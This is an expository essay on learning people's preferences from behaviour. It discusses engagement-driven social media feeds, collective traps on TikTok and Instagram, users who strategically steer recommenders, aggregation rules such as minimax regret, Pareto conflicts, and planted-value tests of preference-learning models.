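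Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. A learner that relied on time spent would therefore infer that users prefer this feed by a wide margin. When asked, users said they preferred it only slightly overall, and for politics they preferred the alternative.

The chronological set is a useful comparison because it reflects people's own decisions about whom to follow, but the algorithm still influences it, since people often follow accounts the algorithm has shown them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and they judged tweets one at a time in a survey instead of scrolling through a feed.

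### Why a reply means something different from a like

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked at which kinds of reaction X learns from. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users to fill in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A browser extension collected their feeds, and a language model labeled the values each post expressed.

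The researchers ranked the 19 values by their importance to each person and compared each person's ranking with several others. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts people followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. But it was −0.15 with the values the algorithm favored when it chose among those posts (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans).

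People's own reactions suggest a reason:

| Reaction | Correlation with Democrats' values | Correlation with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of reactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, if someone leaves 93 likes and 7 replies, the replies count for about twice as much as the likes. The feed may then show them more posts to argue with, which leads to more replies.

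Reactions from the platform as a whole also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A feed that learns from everyone's reactions could therefore suit one group better than the other, even if it treated both the same.

The evidence about reactions is thin, because it comes from 961 reactions by only 149 of the 1,023 people whose viewing the researchers recorded. Most people left no labeled reaction in the day the researchers followed them, so even a perfect reading of likes and replies would miss them. Epstein and colleagues didn't test whether replies cause the mismatch, and they call for experiments that would. When they repeated the study, they found a similar gap between the parties, but this time the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, at 0.04.

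The feed has also changed since then. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, who confirmed that the algorithm once favored replies but said it no longer does. He said X started giving much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts and that this cut infuriating content by a factor of about ten. A learner that compared clicks from before and after the change could easily mistake the effect of the new weighting for a change in what users want.

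One remedy is to use surveys to work out what each kind of reaction means. Suppose people say they want more posts similar to 60 percent of the ones they see, 80 percent of the ones they like and 45 percent of the ones they reply to. A like is then evidence that someone wants more of the same, and a reply is evidence that they don't. In 2021, Smitha Milli and colleagues developed a statistical model along these lines to interpret reactions in a way that fits people's stated preferences.

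### The costs of ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also tested ranking posts by what people say they want, building each person's feed from the 10 tweets they rated highest out of the roughly 20 they had seen. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility toward the reader's own side but about as much toward the other side. In the earlier version of the paper, 16 percent of political tweets in the algorithm's feed came from the reader's opponents, compared with 11 percent in the chronological feed, so the algorithm had been exposing people to more opposing views.

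The researchers could avoid some of this by breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility, but that would add a goal users hadn't asked for. With only 20 tweets to choose from, it's also hard to know what people would pick if the feed offered more polite tweets from the other side.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually want to consume with those based on what they ideally want. People were less likely to choose the ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less. But afterward they felt they had spent their time better, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Enjoyment and later satisfaction are both plausible measures of value, and here they rank the two kinds of recommendations differently.

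It can also be hard to turn several stated values into one feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people set sliders for the 19 values and reordered each person's feed to match. The new order had almost nothing in common with the platform's. Without labels, people correctly told the two feeds apart 73 percent of the time if they had used one slider, but only 62 percent of the time if they had used several. A person's values may conflict, and few posts express all of them at once.

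People's stated preferences can also depend on whom they have in mind. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who engaged with less reliable news than they said they wanted. When asked to put together a feed for an imaginary person, the participants prioritized accuracy and diversity, but they also made room for entertainment and considered that person's friends and circumstances. The study can't show how common the gap is, because it excluded people who didn't have one.

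### Paying to make everyone leave

Ratings of individual posts don't show whether people are glad the platform exists. Jana and Karl both drove on a street they would have preferred without cars, and people may, for much the same reason, use an app they would prefer didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students.

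The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The students knew that the researchers might later offer them a randomly chosen amount, but only if it was at least as much as they had asked for. This gives students a reason to answer honestly. If a student would accept 40 dollars but asks for 60, and the random amount is 50, she misses a deal she would have liked.

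The researchers then asked what students would want if the other participants at their university were also being asked to leave, so that some of them presumably would. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at their university to leave together, themselves included. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, summarize the average answers:

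| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Needs to be paid $55 | Needs to be paid $47 |
| The user, while others are also asked to leave | Needs to be paid $39 | Needs to be paid $37 |
| Everyone, according to users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone, according to users and nonusers | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

About 90 percent of users put a positive value on keeping their own account while others stayed. But when the choice was whether everyone would leave, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform.

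The average user is 24 dollars worse off than on a campus without TikTok. Quitting while everyone else stays would cost this user another 55 dollars, for a total loss of 79. Using TikTok is therefore the better choice for each student, although the average user would be better off if nobody had it. A learner can recover the 55-dollar loss from students' use of the app or from the payment they would require to quit, but it cannot recover the 24-dollar loss from either.

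Usage data are even less informative about people who don't use the platform. Among nonusers, 83 percent would pay something to have others leave TikTok, and 56 percent would pay to have others leave Instagram. These students generate no usage data, so the data don't record the harm to them.

Users who wished a platform didn't exist most often said they still used it because they feared missing out. This was the main reason for 76 percent of those users on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok. Among all the students surveyed, 57 percent said they would rather live in a world without TikTok and 58 percent said the same of Instagram. Only 5 percent said so of Maps, which has no social side, so the students weren't simply objecting to all their apps.

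The exact share of users who feel trapped clearly depends on how one asks. In the payment question, 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on it, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46 percent put a negative value on the platform and 57 percent preferred a world without it. The two questions also ask about different changes, since four weeks without TikTok on campus is a much smaller change than a world without it.

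The sample consisted only of college students, who use social media heavily and spend much of their time with one another. Bursztyn and colleagues say that older adults may worry less about missing out and rely on the platforms more for information. Even among the students, many users wanted to keep the platforms. Averaging dollar valuations also gives more weight to students who can afford to pay more, as markets do. Some of the researchers have a commercial stake in the topic because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together.

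### Users who steer the algorithm

Many users think about what the platform will do with their reactions, but this section has so far assumed that they don't. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) distinguishes naive users, who do whatever is best for them right now, from strategic users, who also consider how their behavior will change their recommendations.

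In a version of the paper's main example, Zoe enjoys 80 percent of horror films and 10 percent of comedies. The platform sorts viewers into only three types: horror fans, comedy fans and people who like both. If Zoe clicks on everything she would enjoy, the platform classifies her as liking both and fills half her feed with comedies, so she enjoys 45 percent of what it recommends. If she ignores every comedy, it classifies her as a horror fan and she enjoys almost 80 percent. The platform benefits too, because she clicks more often.

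The harm comes when someone uses the data for another purpose. Suppose the platform decides to stop recommending horror films because they are violent. It infers from its records that Zoe will never click on a comedy, so it expects to lose her. But after the change she would click on one in ten, since she would no longer have a reason to avoid them. Correcting for exposure doesn't help, because the platform occasionally showed her comedies and she ignored them on purpose. If many people behave like Zoe, the learner will infer that horror fans dislike all comedies. Cen and colleagues also show that a platform can do worse after adding more types of viewer to its model, a change that would normally improve its recommendations.

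In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether real people behave this way. They built a music player and analyzed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest got no such information.

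The player actually chose every song at random, so differences between the groups couldn't come from the songs. Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that listening time mattered. Participants who expected personal recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure from those who didn't.

In a survey afterward, nearly half the participants said they steer algorithms in everyday life. Some ignore things they like so they won't get too many similar recommendations, and others use private browsing or keep separate accounts for different moods. The experiment's instructions may have made people think about the algorithm more than they usually do, although Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers can't explain most of the effect.

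Steering can also make people look more different than they are. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, likewise found in a large online survey that people choose content partly to influence later recommendations. They model this as a game in which the platform announces how it will recommend content, and new users then choose what to consume while the platform learns their preferences. Suppose someone likes both a current hit and Portuguese folk music. Nearly everyone clicks on the hit, so clicking on it won't help the platform find more folk music. If this person skips the hit, the platform learns about the folk music faster, but a learner will underestimate how much the person has in common with everyone else. A method that sorts people into types would then find groups that are too far apart.

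Caltech's description of this work lists three possible remedies. The platform could rely more on the information it already has about people's preferences, tell users that it won't base recommendations on clicks on mainstream content, or start with items that are somewhat personal but will probably appeal to most people.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users won't steer, because they know little about how the algorithm works and have little reason to make the effort. The music experiment is evidence against this, since a single sentence about the algorithm was enough to change what people did. People also don't need to understand the algorithm correctly to steer. If their theories about it differ, their distortions may differ too, which would make the bias harder to correct than if everyone steered in the same way.

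A platform could estimate the bias by telling a random group of users that their reactions won't affect their feeds for a week and comparing them with everyone else, but this works only if those users believe what they are told. Platforms could also switch to signals that users don't know about, but Cen and colleagues warn that users would learn to adapt, platforms would switch again, and trust would erode. Some TikTok users have already changed how they scroll after learning that it affects their feeds. Cen and colleagues would rather give people fewer reasons to steer their feeds through their behavior, for example by letting them choose among several algorithms or say directly what is wrong with their recommendations.

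## Reporting conclusions without choosing an aggregation rule

A viewer who never clicks on comedies may dislike them or may be trying to influence what the feed recommends, and the clicks may not show which. Even a careful learner may therefore end up with several accounts of what people want that all fit its data. It may also have no instructions on how to weigh one person's interests against another's. It can still report a good deal if it keeps these two problems separate.

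### One example, two unknowns

Suppose the city can afford one of three policies. Policy A widens the main road, B extends the tram and C adds bus lanes. Under reading 1 of the travel records, people mostly travel the way they like. Under reading 2, many copy their colleagues, so drivers would get more out of public transport than their driving suggests, and riders get less out of it than their riding suggests. The learner estimates what each policy would be worth, assuming for simplicity that everyone within a group is alike:

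| | A: wider road | B: longer tram line | C: bus lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, reading 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Riders, reading 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Drivers, reading 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Riders, reading 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

B is better than C for both groups under both readings. The learner can report this without knowing which reading is right or how much weight each group should get.

Whether comparing A and B requires an aggregation rule depends on the reading. Under reading 2, drivers and riders both prefer B, so good evidence for reading 2 would settle the question without a rule. Under reading 1, drivers prefer A and riders prefer B, so someone would have to choose a rule.

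Drivers prefer A to C and riders prefer C to A whichever reading is right, so a better study of commuters can't settle the choice between A and C. The council has to make that choice only if the tram turns out to be unaffordable, because everyone prefers B to C.

Averaging the readings first would be a mistake. Drivers lose 1 from B compared with A under one reading and gain 1 under the other. If the learner gave the readings equal odds, it would report that drivers value A and B at 5 each and that riders prefer B, which would make B look harmless.

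More data can rule out readings, and Kim and colleagues measure the remaining doubt by how far the truly best behavior could fall short under any reward still in the feasible set. But their method assumes one shared reward, so even a shortfall of zero wouldn't help the council decide how much weight to give drivers and riders.

### What a vote leaves open

Sometimes the council has a rule but doesn't know people's preferences well enough to apply it. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, considers a planner who wants to maximize average utility, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that is comparable between people. The planner knows how well off people are now and how they voted on a proposal. Everyone votes for the option that is better for them.

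Suppose 40 percent vote for a new tram and 60 percent vote against it:

| Voters | Average utility now | Lowest possible with the tram | Highest possible with the tram |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the tram (40%) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Against the tram (60%) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Everyone | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

People who voted for the tram must gain from it and people who voted against it must lose, but either change could be slight. Average utility with the tram therefore lies between 0.08 and 0.64, a range that includes the current average of 0.32. Manski shows that the range always includes the current average unless everyone votes the same way, so a divided vote never shows which policy has the higher average utility.

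The planner still has to decide, and one option is the maximin criterion, which picks the policy with the best worst case. This always favors the status quo, because the proposal's worst case is always below it. Minimax regret instead picks the policy whose largest possible loss, compared with the best choice, is smallest. Here the council could lose up to 0.32 by rejecting the tram and up to 0.24 by building it, so under this criterion it builds the tram, although 60 percent of voters oppose it. In general, a planner using minimax regret adopts a proposal if the share of votes in favor exceeds current average utility. Manski thinks societies that want to maximize utility should seriously consider voting thresholds that rise with how well off people already are.

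So even a planner with a fixed rule for weighing people needs another one for handling doubt.

Conclusions become more uncertain when people may choose badly. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) summarizes an earlier result of Manski's that applies when each option either helps someone or doesn't. Suppose a tram pass would help 70 percent of a city's residents and a parking permit would help 60 percent. The city can give everyone the same thing or let people choose. If people always choose well, free choice helps everyone who would benefit from at least one option, which could be the whole city. If they always choose badly, it helps only those who would benefit from both, which could be as few as 70 + 60 − 100 = 30 percent. The city therefore can't tell whether free choice would help more people than giving everyone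 a tram pass.

The estimate that between 40 and 80 percent of staff wanted to enroll in the pension plan relied on assumptions about who follows a default. Manski and Sheshinski object to economists recommending a best policy without establishing such assumptions, a practice they call "incredible certitude". They add that researchers should treat the planner's rationality as limited too.

### Choices that never reverse

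A learner can also look for comparisons on which a person's choices never conflict. Suppose Alma buys a monthly pass when her ticket app lists it first and a ten-trip card when the app lists that first. She never buys single tickets when either of the others is available. The learner can't determine whether she is better off with the pass or the card, but it can rank both above single tickets.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) builds a theory of welfare on such comparisons. One option is unambiguously chosen over a second if the person never picks the second when both are available. This must hold under all conditions that may affect the choice but that a planner wouldn't treat as part of the outcome, such as the order of a list, a default or the time of the decision.

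This ranking can't go in circles. Suppose the pass unambiguously beat the card, the card beat single tickets and single tickets beat the pass. If the app offered all three, Alma couldn't pick any of them, because each loses to another. But she has to pick one, so at least one of the comparisons must be false. This argument works only if the learner knows, or can predict, what she would choose from all three.

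Bernheim and Rangel also turn inconsistent choices into a range of money values. If Alma would accept 20 euros for the loss of a tram line when asked one way and 35 euros when asked another, then more than 35 clearly compensates her and less than 20 clearly doesn't. The range narrows to a single number as her choices become more consistent.

For a group, Bernheim and Rangel call one option an improvement if everyone unambiguously chooses it over the other. This resembles the test that B passed against C, with conditions of choice replacing readings. Only one reading of a person's records can be right, so evidence can eliminate the others. But Alma really does make both choices, so ignoring one of them requires a judgment about which choices count. Bernheim and Rangel allow such judgments, for example to exclude situations that confuse people, but want researchers to state and justify them.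 Without exclusions, a driver who has never heard of the tram and drives every day would count as unambiguously choosing to drive.

### When unanimity settles too little

An obvious objection is that the residents of a large city will almost never all agree. If each person's preference between two policies were a coin toss, ten people would all agree about one time in 500. Real preferences are more alike, but a city has many more than ten residents, and each extra reading adds another set of preferences that must agree.

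Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion can settle very little. In one of their examples, a person gives extra weight to the present. If each period is a day and the person marks down everything after today by 5 percent, one plan ranks above another only if it is still better after its benefits lose 5 percent for every day of delay. A benefit two months away then counts for less than 5 percent of its value, so the criterion may rank ways of putting off a chore but not ways of saving for retirement. They also prove that when every choice counts, no alternative improves on the outcome of a competitive market for everyone, however inconsistently consumers choose, but this result reflects the weakness of the test as much as the virtues of markets.

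One reply is to show the result under several rules. In the city, 60 percent of residents drive and 40 percent ride, which gives:

| Rule | Best under reading 1 | Best under reading 2 | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all residents | B | B | A tie under reading 1, A under reading 2 |
| Worse-off group first | B | B | C under both |
| Majority vote | A | B | A under both |

The learner can report to the council that B wins unless reading 1 is right and the council follows the majority. It can also report the weights at which a conclusion changes. For example, under reading 1, B has a higher weighted sum than A unless drivers get more than 80 percent of the weight. The council can then see what its choice of rule would change, as in the 60/40 example, where majority rule and Borda count picked different plans.

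These extra conclusions require extra assumptions. If drivers' utilities should be twice what the learner measured, the limit of 80 percent falls to 67 percent. No such change would affect the ranking of B over C. The choice of rules to display also matters, because a table with five versions of majority rule would make A look stronger.

Another reply is to fix one rule and look for a policy that does reasonably well under every reading. Suppose the council of a suburb where 90 percent of people drive wants the highest average:

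| Policy | Average, reading 1 | Average, reading 2 | Largest possible loss from choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| B | 4.2 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

The council would pick A under maximin, because A's worst average is 4.7, and B under minimax regret. If it maximized the expected average, it would pick A only if it thought reading 1 was more than about 71 percent likely.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares similar strategies for IRL, where the feasible set contains infinitely many rewards. Many methods pick one reward that fits and act on it, which often fails in new conditions. Minimizing the largest possible loss is safer, but it can be too cautious and hard to compute. It also requires a limit on the size of rewards, because otherwise the possible loss is infinite. It isn't clear how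 the choice of limit biases the answer.

Averaging over the feasible set lies between these extremes, but the learner has to decide how much weight to give each reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that weighting all rewards within a fixed range equally can favor some behaviors over others before any data arrive. They propose weights that treat all behaviors equally. For a person who makes no mistakes, the average reward is then 1 for whatever the person did in each situation they reached and 0 for the alternatives. When the direction keys in a simulated grid were reversed, the method mostly tried to repeat the demonstrated moves. On this account, a commuter who drives would value driving itself. Without other information, averaging seems to give the learner little more than imitation.

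Minimax regret can also guide a council that has a study but doubts that it applies. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a result by the economist Jörg Stoye for a planner who knows only how far a study's true effect could differ from the effect in the target population. If that possible difference is small compared with the sampling error, the planner should choose the option that did better in the study. If it is larger, the planner should choose partly at random, with odds that depend on the study's results. If it is large enough, the planner should ignore the study.

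### Unanimity is a moral assumption too

Unanimity looks harmless, but it is a moral principle that binds the group whatever its members' preferences are about.

Sen's example of how the Pareto principle can conflict with private choice involves two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. One man, a prude, would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than have the other man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

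Suppose each man may decide whether he reads the book or nobody does. The prude chooses that nobody read it, and the other man chooses to read it himself. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the other man reading it. These three comparisons form a cycle, so a ranking has to override either one man's private choice or their unanimous preference.

A survey that asks about other people's lives could easily put a learner in this position. The learner could count only people's preferences about their own travel, but then it would ignore someone kept awake by their neighbors' cars. Somebody has to decide which preferences count, even for a report that uses no rule beyond unanimity.

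Someone also has to decide who counts as "everyone". In the campus experiment, most students who didn't use TikTok would have paid to have others leave it, but TikTok's usage data didn't include those students.

### Testing readings under new conditions

Held-out data can't distinguish two readings that make the same predictions under current conditions. To tell them apart, the city has to make a change for which the two readings predict different results.

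For example, a large employer could move some randomly chosen drivers into teams where most people take the tram, without changing where they work. Under reading 1 they should keep driving, and under reading 2 many should switch. The learner should write down both predictions beforehand. The result may also be mixed if only half the drivers were copying their colleagues. The other half may then still prefer A to B, and the council would need an aggregation rule after all.

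An early experiment with AI assistants shows why new conditions matter. In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) had copies of the language model GPT-4 play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. An assistant watched the players and rewrote its own instructions to match the norm they seemed to follow. After one revision, its offers closely matched theirs.

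Then the researchers replaced dollars with grams of medicine. The assistant had learned a selfish norm, but its offers now depended strongly on its starting tendency, which the researchers had set to altruistic. More tests with dollars would not have revealed this. People might reasonably share medicine differently from money, so it isn't obvious what the assistant should have done. But it made its offers confidently, which hid the fact that it had no evidence about medicine.

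The experiment also contained an aggregation rule that nobody had chosen. When 80 percent of the players were selfish and 20 percent altruistic, the assistant became selfish in about 80 percent of runs and altruistic in the rest, as if it had copied a player picked at random in each run.

Later research has addressed the problem of new conditions more directly. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the environment will change, and the 2026 study of simulated chefs tested its inferred rewards by putting a new partner in the kitchen. These tests use simulated agents, so they don't show how well norms inferred from people's behavior carry over to new conditions.

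Some trials have to change conditions for everyone in an area at once. Giving one driver a free tram pass can't show what that driver would gain from fewer cars, just as Jana's travel choices couldn't show how much Karl's car bothered her. The city could close a few randomly chosen streets to cars for a month, or make the tram free across whole districts, and compare them with similar places where nothing changed. If people adjust slowly, a month may be too short.

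The learner should also ask people what they prefer. Travel records and survey answers tend to mislead for different reasons, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence than more of either. If drivers say in private that they would rather have B, that supports reading 2. Reading 2 could still be right if they say they prefer A, because they may never have tried the tram.

### Planting the answer

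None of these checks compares the learner's answer with people's true values, because nobody has a record of them. Researchers can instead invent a population with known values, simulate its choices and check whether the method recovers those values.

Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, did this on a large scale for decisions about who should get humanitarian aid first. The model is meant to learn from people's answers to dilemmas in six languages, but Nowak had so far collected only 206 test responses. Nowak therefore simulated a population of eight moral types that weighted seven criteria differently, and planted some biases, including favoring one's own group. The simulated people made 98 million usable choices. Nowak withheld their true values from the model during training and fixed 16 checks in advance.

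The model passed every test. It ranked the seven criteria in the right order and sorted people into types fairly well. It also attributed most of the favoritism to one of its eight estimated types instead of spreading it across the population. It predicted only 71 percent of individual choices, but Nowak had built in a lot of random variation, so a much higher figure would have suggested that the model was fitting noise.

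Nowak points out that two of the passed checks show less than their names suggest. One check allowed a small difference in the wrong direction, and another had such a wide margin that a result outside the intended range still passed. A bigger limitation is that the simulated people chose almost as the model assumes, by adding up weighted criteria and some random noise. The test shows that the model can find the values of people who choose that way. Nowak writes that the checks reveal "nothing about human values".

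The study also shows that even a carefully designed system can contain an unintended aggregation rule. Its planner scores a plan by the share of a household's need it meets, regardless of how many people live there. Meeting the same share for a household of eight scores the same as for a household of two but costs roughly three times as much, so the planner tends to favor small households. Nowak discloses this. Checking whether the model recovers the planted weights wouldn't reveal the problem, because the planner can apply the right weights to the wrong unit.

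A city could make the test harder by planting populations that break the model's assumptions, in which some people copy their colleagues and others don't know about the tram. It could also plant two populations that behave identically but want different things, like the drivers under readings 1 and 2. A good method should then report both possibilities. A method that confidently reports that everyone prefers B to A has failed, even if it predicts every trip.
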